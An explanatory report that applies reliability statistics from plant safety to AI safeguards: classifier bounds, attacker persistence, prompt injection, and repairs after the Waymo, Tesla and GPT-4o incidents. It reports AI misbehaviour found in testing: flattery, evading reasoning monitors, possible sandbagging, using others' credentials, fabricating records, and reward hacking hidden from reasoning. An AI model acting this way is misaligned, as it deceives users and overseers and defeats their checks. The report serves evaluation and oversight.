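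The rule makes more sense because Health Canada also requires the manufacturer to look for the most probable cause of a failure and correct it. Staff identify the microbe's species when practical, because that can point to the source. For example, a species that lives on skin suggests a problem with the people in the room. If the source contaminated nine runs in ten and the correction did nothing, the line would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three runs. As with the seven generator tests, a short series is good evidence that a frequent, identified problem is gone, but it would usually miss a problem that seldom occurs.

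The manufacturer must also review its production records since the last successful run, which may have been six months earlier, and assess whether the batches made in that time could be contaminated. It must hold back everything made on the line after the failed run until it has resolved the problem.

Health Canada guards against test runs that miss contamination. When the waiting period ends, staff add microbes to some of the filled containers to confirm that growth would have occurred. During the run, they may not discard more containers than in normal production, since the discarded ones might be contaminated. Even with these safeguards, Health Canada doesn't accept the runs as the main evidence that a process is sterile, because every monitoring method has limited reliability on its own.

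### Spacing the tests

When a cause comes and goes, how long the tests continue can matter more than how many are run. If contamination returns at random, the calculation for failure-free hours applies, and 95% confidence requires a clean period about three times as long as the average interval between returns. Ruling out contamination that returned every 30 days on average would therefore take about 90 clean days, even if staff ran a hundred tests on the first day. They also need to test often enough to catch each return before the contamination clears by itself.

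Tests should cover different conditions as well as different dates. In its guide, Health Canada requires the first three runs on a new line to include every working shift, because three runs with the day crew would not test the night crew. It also asks manufacturers to look for patterns, such as isolated high readings that always follow planned maintenance. Testing every Monday could miss this pattern if maintenance is on Thursdays and the air is clean again by the weekend.

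Perry's plan after the third set of failures combined a short series of tests with a longer one. Staff replaced all eight solenoid valves and operated each new one ten times before the reactor restarted. Those ten operations were a reasonable check for loose debris or a faulty part, but not for rubber that hardens over months. The plan then called for weekly tests until a shutdown in early January, followed by tests every two weeks for a month. Two months without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only causes that recur more often than about once every 20 days.

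The weekly tests alternated between the inner and outer valves, which engineers call staggered testing. If a plant tests all the valves on the same day every two weeks, a fault that affects both groups at once stays hidden for a week on average. Testing the inner valves one week and the outer valves the next reduces that average to three and a half days with the same number of tests.

The NRC staff review reprinted in *Affected Technical Specification Pages* describes the drawbacks of staggered testing. Crews have to set up their equipment separately for each test, and one plant needed extra operators and overtime. Opening the protection system cabinets more often may also increase the chance of shutting down the reactor by accident. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a few months after a suspected common-cause failure than permanently. But a few months of testing can't rule out the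 rarest causes. Ruling out contamination that returned about once a year would take three years without finding any, so in practice a plant has to find the source.

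## Can the same counting be applied to an AI safety layer?

A plant may need years to collect enough clean tests, but an AI developer can send a filter 3,000 harmful requests in an afternoon. It is harder to know how well those requests represent the ones the filter will face in use.

For an AI safety layer, the PFD is the share of demands that get through. What counts as a demand, and as getting through, depends on the layer:

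| Safety layer | Demand | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that screens requests | A harmful request | The classifier passes it to the model |
| Trained refusal | A harmful request that reaches the model | The model gives real help |
| Monitor of an AI agent | A harmful action by the agent | The monitor raises no alarm, or raises it too late |

Many services have several layers, and testers must examine each one separately, as they did with the two trip devices at Salem. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of an OpenAI model that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, had access to a version with the separate classifiers switched off. Versions with the full production safeguards refused the task every time, so tests of the complete system would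 not have revealed the weakness.

The PFD also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocks everything has a PFD of zero. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it stops about ten harmless requests for every harmful one. A repair can get a perfect score just by making the classifier stricter, so developers also need to test the classifier on harmless requests. OpenAI reports both kinds of test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

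### A repaired classifier that misses nothing

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier that let some harmful requests through, then tests the repaired system with 3,000 harmful requests. A second AI model judges each reply and records a miss if the reply gives real help. It records no misses. By the zero-failure formula, the upper bound on the PFD at 95% confidence is 0.1%.

But the developer started with 100 ideas for harmful requests and had a model reword each one 30 ways. If the rewording makes no difference, the classifier catches either all 30 variants of an idea or none. The test then contains only 100 independent observations, and the bound is 3%.

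Most cases fall between these two. Statisticians measure the overlap with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per idea and ρ is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same idea. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives roughly how many independent tests they equal. With 30 variants and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 prompts count as about 770 independent tests, and the bound is 0.39%. With a ρ of 0.5, they count as about 190, and the bound is 1.5%.

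*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this kind of correction for AI tests in general. The correction adjusts the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary from one set of questions to another. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, corrected standard errors can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so a threefold correction would make 3,000 prompts equivalent to about 330 independent tests and raise the bound to 0.9%.

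If the classifier blocks every request, the results can't show how large ρ is, because variants of the same idea agree no more closely than variants of different ideas. The scores are more useful, since classifiers usually score each request and block it if the score is above a threshold. If all 30 variants of an idea get nearly the same score, they are close to being a single test. The scores also show the margin, as the force measurements did at Salem. A group of requests that scored just above the threshold is a warning even if none got through.

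If the judge overlooks a fifth of misses at random, the real PFD could be 1.25 times as high as it looks, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%. Developers can measure this error by testing the judge on replies that experts have already identified as harmful. A judge that catches 80 out of 100 such replies could have a true detection rate as low as 71%, which would raise the bound to 0.14%.

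The correction is small only because the errors are random. A judge with too little chemistry knowledge to recognise working instructions will overlook every miss of that kind, and adding more prompts won't help. If the judge can't detect a fifth of the ideas that get through, and all variants of an idea pass or fail together, the bound rises from 3% to 3.7%.

The last column of the table shows how many misses each bound would allow if a million harmful requests arrived.

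| What the 3,000 passes represent | Upper bound on PFD (95% confidence) | Misses per million at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent tests, perfect judge | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| The same, but the judge overlooks a fifth of misses at random | 0.12% | 1,250 |
| Partly overlapping prompts, standard error three times as large | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 100 ideas whose variants pass or fail together | 3.0% | 30,000 |
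| The same, but the judge is blind to a fifth of the ideas | 3.7% | 37,000 |

The true number of misses could be far lower, but even the first row gives little reason to expect none. With a uniform prior, the chance of handling the next million harmful requests without a miss is about 0.3%. Showing that a million requests would produce fewer than one miss on average takes about 3 million independent tests. Computers could run that many, but nobody could think of 3 million separate ideas for tests.

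#### Error bars for short tests

Many AI tests are much shorter than this, and the usual formula for their error bars can be badly wrong. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results tends to follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and its examples include a benchmark with only 20.

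If a model fails one of 20 questions, the formula gives a failure rate between −5% and 15%, while an exact calculation gives 0.1% to 25%. If the model fails none, the formula gives a failure rate of zero with no margin of error, although the true rate could be as high as 14%. For safety layers, this problem persists beyond a few hundred questions, because the formula still gives zero with no margin of error when a layer misses none of 3,000 prompts.

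### Prompts that shaped the repair

Prompts that the developer used to make the repair no longer count as tests of reliability. The developer would have kept adjusting the classifier until it caught them, and a classifier that had only memorised them would catch them too. Rerunning them is still worthwhile because it shows that the known fault is gone. OpenAI does this with attacks found in earlier rounds of testing. But to estimate the PFD, the developer needs a held-out set of prompts that nobody used in making the repair.

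Holding out whole ideas is important. If the developer sets aside a random tenth of the 3,000 prompts and trains on the rest, a typical held-out prompt will have about 26 rewordings in the training data. Setting aside ten complete ideas avoids this, but ten ideas without a miss may support a bound of only 26%. Collecting 100 new ideas would be better, preferably from people who did not work on the repair.

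Even a good held-out set becomes less useful each time the developer uses it, as with the repeated software tests that Littlewood and Wright criticised. If the developer produces 20 classifiers that each have a PFD of 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes 3,000 independent tests. The problem is worse if the developer looks at which held-out prompts got through and fixes those specific failures.

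For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used AI models as attackers to generate harmful prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had not generated any training data. This is a stronger check than holding out prompts from an attacker used in training, because a new attacker is more likely to try different ideas.

The same test is less suitable for comparing GPT-6 Astra with older models, because the attackers had designed their prompts to defeat those models. Suppose an old and a new model each miss 1% of harmful prompts, independently of each other. On a test made up only of prompts the old model missed, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 1% of the time, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI notes that the older models' lower scores are expected and do not represent their performance on real traffic.

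SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October 2026 and received updated versions a week later. When retested with the classifiers off, an updated version refused every request on the task that had exposed the problem. This is strong evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported problem, but weaker evidence about other harmful requests in biology, because OpenAI already knew which task that was.

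### Attackers choose the demands

Suppose that 990,000 out of a million harmful requests come from people who make no special effort, and the classifier misses 0.01% of them. The other 10,000 come from skilled attackers, and it misses 20% of those. About 2,100 requests get through, a PFD of 0.21%, and about 95% of them come from skilled attackers. A test of 3,000 ordinary requests has a 74% chance of finding no misses. If it finds none, the developer would claim a bound of 0.1%.

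If the attackers' method spreads and 100,000 of the million requests use it, about 20,000 get past the classifier. The PFD rises almost tenfold to 2%, though nobody has changed the classifier. A valve's PFD also depends on its operating conditions, but those conditions do not change in response to the valve's weaknesses.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore measures some results over a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. The attackers in this test can adjust their approach after each answer, so a calculation that assumes independence may understate their chances.

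Prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, illustrates how persistence helps an attacker. In one set of automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. That cuts the failure rate to about one-eighteenth of what it was. But an attacker making independent attempts as effective as those in the tests would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries.

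For determined attackers, it may be better to count each campaign as one demand. A developer could hire 20 skilled testers, give each a month, and record whether anyone succeeds. If all 20 fail, the upper bound on the share of such campaigns that would succeed is 14%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 campaigns with no successes. Such a bound is much more informative than one for single prompts, but the tests are more expensive.

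#### When to test again

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has proposed five principles for testing safeguards against misuse. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* presents them as a series of steps, which starts with stating what the safeguards must achieve and includes planning further assessment after release.

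The further assessment is needed because a test result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. AISI, in an account of its own testing first published in 2024, lists outside developments that can affect what users can get from a model, including new software for running AI agents and newly discovered ways around safeguards. When a new way around safeguards is discovered, the developer should add attacks that use it to the tests, because passing the old set has become less relevant.

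Updating the model is an equally good reason to test again. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the newer model was at first less resistant to attempts to get round its rules, and OpenAI responded by adjusting when it refuses. Anyone who had applied September's test results to the new model would have overestimated its resistance. Treating the updated model as new, as in Littlewood's conservative approach to repaired software, would have avoided that mistake.

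### Tests that the model recognises

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in use, which can distort the result. This mainly affects models that reason about their situation. A small classifier that scores one text at a time is less prone to it, but may still do better on test prompts if they share a style that real requests lack.

Models could tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a study of nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. All the models guessed "test" too often, so some of those guesses reflected a general bias toward that answer.

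A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour, and Anthropic found some evidence that it does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested, or refused to go along with the exercise, in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious material, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results.

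Models appear to be recognising tests more often. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These two findings are more worrying together because researchers often detect recognition by reading that reasoning, and would not count a model that recognises a test without writing that it has.

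Anthropic raises the same concern in its 2026 risk report. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to the report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and the methods for measuring this are imperfect. Anthropic also considers the possibility that models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make them look safer than they are.

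#### Recognition can also make results look worse

In a study published in November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings during programming work, then compared the results with similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually fear the opposite bias, that models behave better when tested. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

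The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Attempts in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time. When the model guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions, only 23% succeeded, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones and that six models are a small sample.

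This makes it hard to correct a bound for test recognition. Suppose a model recognises 70% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 900 of the 3,000 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.33%. If it also recognises the other 30% but doesn't write that it does, none of the tests show how it behaves on demands it doesn't take for tests. But if the model behaves worse when it misunderstands the purpose of a test, the original result may be too pessimistic.

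Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence so far, though it may be a sensible assumption when a wrong answer would be dangerous. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. So the test was useful for ranking the models, even though it gave the wrong failure rate for each.

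More realistic tests should help. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. When the conversation used tools such as a code repository, another model simulates the tools' responses. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company. But a model can still tell from inconsistencies in the simulated responses that the situation is artificial, and OpenAI expects each generation to be better at noticing them.

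### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A language model's answers vary at random, so it might refuse the same request 9,999 times and then give a harmful answer. Testers who send each request once would almost certainly miss this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a sample, then using the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more requests.

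As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 requests does so once in 1,000 tries. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a straight line through these points reaches 1 in 100 for the most dangerous of 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 for the most dangerous of 100,000. If the less dangerous requests follow the same pattern, sending each of the 1,000 requests once has less than a 1% chance of revealing any failure. Sending 100,000 requests once each would produce about one failure on average.

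This lets developers learn from tests that ended without a visible failure. The repeated sampling takes computing power, but it doesn't require 100,000 different requests. The method doesn't apply directly to a classifier that always gives the same request the same score, though a developer could study the lowest scores on harmful requests in a similar way.

The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on future requests resembling past ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that past requests will be representative for many kinds of risk, and suggests sampling from earlier use or a small trial release. Developers could also update the forecast as real requests arrive. This seems reasonable for ordinary users, but a skilled attacker's request is not a random draw from past traffic and could be far more dangerous than the trend predicts.

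The main alternative is to search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for misbehaviour, and lets them change the task and try again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Such searches can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, and the developer can then estimate how often those occur. The search results do not themselves give a failure rate, because the agents choose the situations most likely to cause a failure.

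### Whether a failure rate is worth stating

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* supports the view that measurements of safeguards can guide real decisions. It gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses that estimate to judge how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. Measuring effort partly addresses the problem that attackers choose their inputs, because a safeguard that takes months to defeat prevents more misuse than one that takes an hour, even if both eventually fail.

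*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a result without failures is weak evidence if the model recognised the test. It discusses a test in which OpenAI planted an extra answer in the surrounding software, where the model was not supposed to look. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he regards a similar score from a newer model as a sign that developers are losing ground.

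OpenAI conceded part of this argument in September 2026, when it revised the GPT-6 Astra card to explain that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also warns that error rates on its hardest safety tests do not represent average use, because it built those tests from cases that earlier models handled badly. A 5% failure rate on such a test could correspond to a much lower rate in ordinary use, or to a higher one against a skilled attacker.

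The critics' case is stronger against a single PFD meant to cover every user and situation than against a rate for a specific group of demands. A developer can estimate the share of harmful requests that get through about as well as an engineer can estimate the PFD of a valve, provided the developer has a random sample of those requests from real users, a judge that people have checked and a classifier that stays the same. If 59 month-long attacks by skilled testers all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar attacks would succeed. That claim no longer holds once the developer updates the model or attackers find a better method.

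## How were AI safety layers checked again after real incidents?

Developers have repaired several AI safety layers after faults in real use, and in some cases later events show how well the repair worked. The fullest public records concern cars. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing traffic. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can open an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem.

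### Waymo and the stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must wait until children have got on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a feature that moved a car along if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, it sometimes treated a waiting car as an obstacle to the school bus. All 3,067 vehicles had the fault.

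Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. Its report mentions "successful validation" before the release but doesn't describe the tests or give their number.

In a letter, Austin ISD, the city's school district, reported an independent count of 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district in writing that updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout took another 12 days. In an email on 24 November (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December,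 after every car had received the update.

The district also wanted Waymo to stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had a better fix. Process plants use similar compensating measures during repairs. Waymo refused, but in early December it brought two cars to a four-hour session with seven of the district's buses. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

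#### How much the checks could show

A session of that length can reveal a frequent fault but not a rare one. Waymo said its cars met thousands of school buses a week across the country, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If a car wrongly passed the bus in one of every 1,000 encounters, 200 staged encounters would show no failure 82% of the time. Staged encounters would also leave out most of what happens on a busy street.

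Counting violations in traffic was a better test of the fix. At 1.5 violations a week, if the fix did nothing, there would be only a 5% chance of two school weeks without a violation, so two clean weeks would have been good evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth would take about 20 clean weeks, more than half a school year.

Violations continued in Austin after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district's count had risen from 19 to 23 by late January 2026, while CBS News reported at least two dozen. Allowing for holidays, that is about five violations in six school weeks. An unchanged rate would have produced about nine, with a 12% chance of five or fewer, so this is only weak evidence that the fix helped. Pickford, of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human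 drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning".

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November update had changed the software's priorities, but that change could not protect against a wrong answer from a person. Replaying every failure from the autumn would not have revealed this weakness either.

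The August release may not have caused all the earlier violations. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If any happened before the release, the cars had another fault that Waymo's report does not describe.

#### The inquiry in November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the recall update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents.

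That shows that the update did not end the problem, but not how much it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and about 15 school weeks followed before the end of March. Even if the update had cut the weekly rate by a third, most of the incidents would have come after it. The actual rates are hard to work out because the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

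Waymo says it has had no citations since March. In its recall report, it linked 12 citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, or about 1.7 a week. Roughly 20 school weeks without one would put the current rate below 0.15 a week at 95% confidence, more than 90% lower than before. This assumes that the cars meet as many buses as they did then and that police are as likely to cite them. The clean record is encouraging evidence about the current cars, but Waymo also says it has made significant improvements, so the record is not evidence that the November 2025 update was sufficient by itself.

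None of these violations caused a collision, and Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety chief noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. A fair comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered, and human drivers encounter far more.

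### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Its safety layer consists of controls and warnings meant to stop drivers from relying on Autopilot too much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States, and conceded that these controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

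The fix was a software update. Drivers had to opt in to one part of it and could easily reverse that part, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months*. Another part concerned how drivers switch Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that starting it with a single pull of the stalk was not the default on cars updated in the field, and that NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

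In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation because of the recall and opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the main evidence, which was 20 crashes involving updated cars and the agency's tests of cars with and without the update. With the driver-facing camera covered, the testers found no difference in when the warnings began.

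The crash count alone does not show whether the recall helped. Twenty crashes in four months would be a large improvement if similar driving had led to 40 before the update, but no improvement if it had led to 20. Measuring the effect would require the distance driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. The count does show that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and investigators can examine each crash to see what the warnings did.

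The testers needed only a few cars to compare the warnings. They measured the timing of the warnings with the camera covered, both before and after the update, so they could see directly that the update had not changed it. That result doesn't extend to other conditions or to the rest of the fix.

NHTSA also asked how Tesla had used human behaviour to test whether the recall would work. This was sensible because the fault lay in how people used the system. A warning can appear exactly when it is designed to and still not make a driver look up. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

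By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That count includes cars whose drivers never switched on the optional part or switched it off again. Tesla had also released other safety updates outside the recall, so if crashes fell, it would be unclear which change had caused it.

### OpenAI's flattering update

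In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

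OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions within days, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of the model. Restoring an old version is safer than retraining because its record of use still counts as evidence. That record was incomplete here, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and so had not measured it in the old version either.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. The user trial could not have revealed the fault, even with more users, because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery.

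OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when other results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users a trial before release.

A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the new measurements to compare GPT-4o with the main GPT-5 model. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the sycophancy score fell from 14.5% to 5.2%, a drop of 64%. In a preliminary measurement of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The close agreement suggests that the test measures something that also matters in ordinary use. These results do not show that the new release process caused the improvement, because GPT-5 was a different model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

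### When graders could see the reasoning

Anyone who used the model could see the flattery, but damage to a monitor can be much harder to notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of bad intentions. The reasoning can lose its value as evidence during reinforcement learning. In this process, a model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If graders see the reasoning, training may favour reasoning that looks good over reasoning that reflects what the model is doing, so developers try to hide it from them. Contamination from reasoning leaking to graders can leave the model's ordinary performance unchanged.

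#### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic found that graders had been able to see the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) of its model Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The same technical error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, describes this history in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

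Anthropic had previously found a much smaller leak in Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, but it had not noticed the far larger one in the same model. Redwood argues that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to change its development process so that such a leak could not happen again.

The larger leak would have been easy to find. Redwood suggests inspecting the exact input to the graders for 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 1 in 4,200. But the inspector has to know that the reasoning should not be there, and Redwood thinks miscommunication may have been part of the problem. A random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of catching the smaller leak. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 samples, unless the inspector concentrates on the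 end of training.

Redwood also proposes an automatic check in which testers change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the score changes. If it changes by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader must be using the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

Finding the leak does not show how it affected the models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that these accidents are not the main cause. For instance, training on the final answers can also affect the reasoning. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos did not rely much on the reasoning, so the leak weakened its safety argument less than it might have. Redwood still thought the leak significantly reduced confidence in what the model's reasoning revealed.

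#### OpenAI's evidence that little had changed

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such leaks automatically, ran it on past training, and found that graders had also received the reasoning of several recent models. OpenAI's record had looked clean partly because nobody had been able to check it thoroughly.

OpenAI went further than finding the leak and tried to measure the damage. It gave Redwood an early draft of its findings, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses them. OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence:

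- Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the reasoning.
- A score for how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this score.
- In experiments that deliberately rewarded certain kinds of reasoning, the amount of training was not enough to change the properties OpenAI measured. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had.

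These checks could detect a large effect, and they found none. The reviewer concluded that the checks removed 80% of the concern that news of the leak would otherwise have caused. That figure is a judgement by people who had discussed the work in detail with OpenAI.

Small effects are harder to exclude because graders vary slightly even when none of them can see the reasoning, and that variation could hide a small difference caused by the reasoning. Small differences may matter because training runs are large. The reviewer guesses that a run might contain ten trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the reasoning changed 1% of that grader's scores, the change would involve about 1.5 billion tokens.

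The reviewer is most concerned about rare but important remarks. Suppose a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked it down each time. That would be only about 15 attempts in a million across the whole run (the review gives a figure ten times higher because of an arithmetic error). The model might then stop mentioning the goal while the general monitoring score stayed the same. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

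A more specific measurement could reduce the uncertainty. If a certain kind of remark had appeared in 0.1% of attempts before the leak, about 3,000 later attempts without one would be good evidence that it had become rarer. This comparison requires a measurement on similar tasks from before the leak. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer asked for more experiments on rare remarks about misaligned goals.

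How convincing readers find OpenAI's case also depends on how much they trust the company. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but the reviewer still wrote that the published evidence would not persuade someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report. For example, the amount of training is one of the most important facts for judging the risk, but it was commercially sensitive.

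Correcting the grader also does not remove every effect of the fault. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a change in one model's reasoning could pass to its successors even if their own graders never see reasoning. Scanning each new training run for leaks would not detect this. The search also has to cover training data that came from affected models, just as a check of a dirty air line has to cover the equipment it supplied.

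#### Google's comparison

Google found damage when it examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which graders had seen the reasoning. The result is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Google looked at reward hacking, or getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

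During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so the monitor would have had fewer mentions of it to detect. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention at all rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the two measures cover the same hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

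In a comparable Google run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the exposure, rather than something else about the training, caused the drop. Two runs are still little evidence of how large the effect would be in another model.

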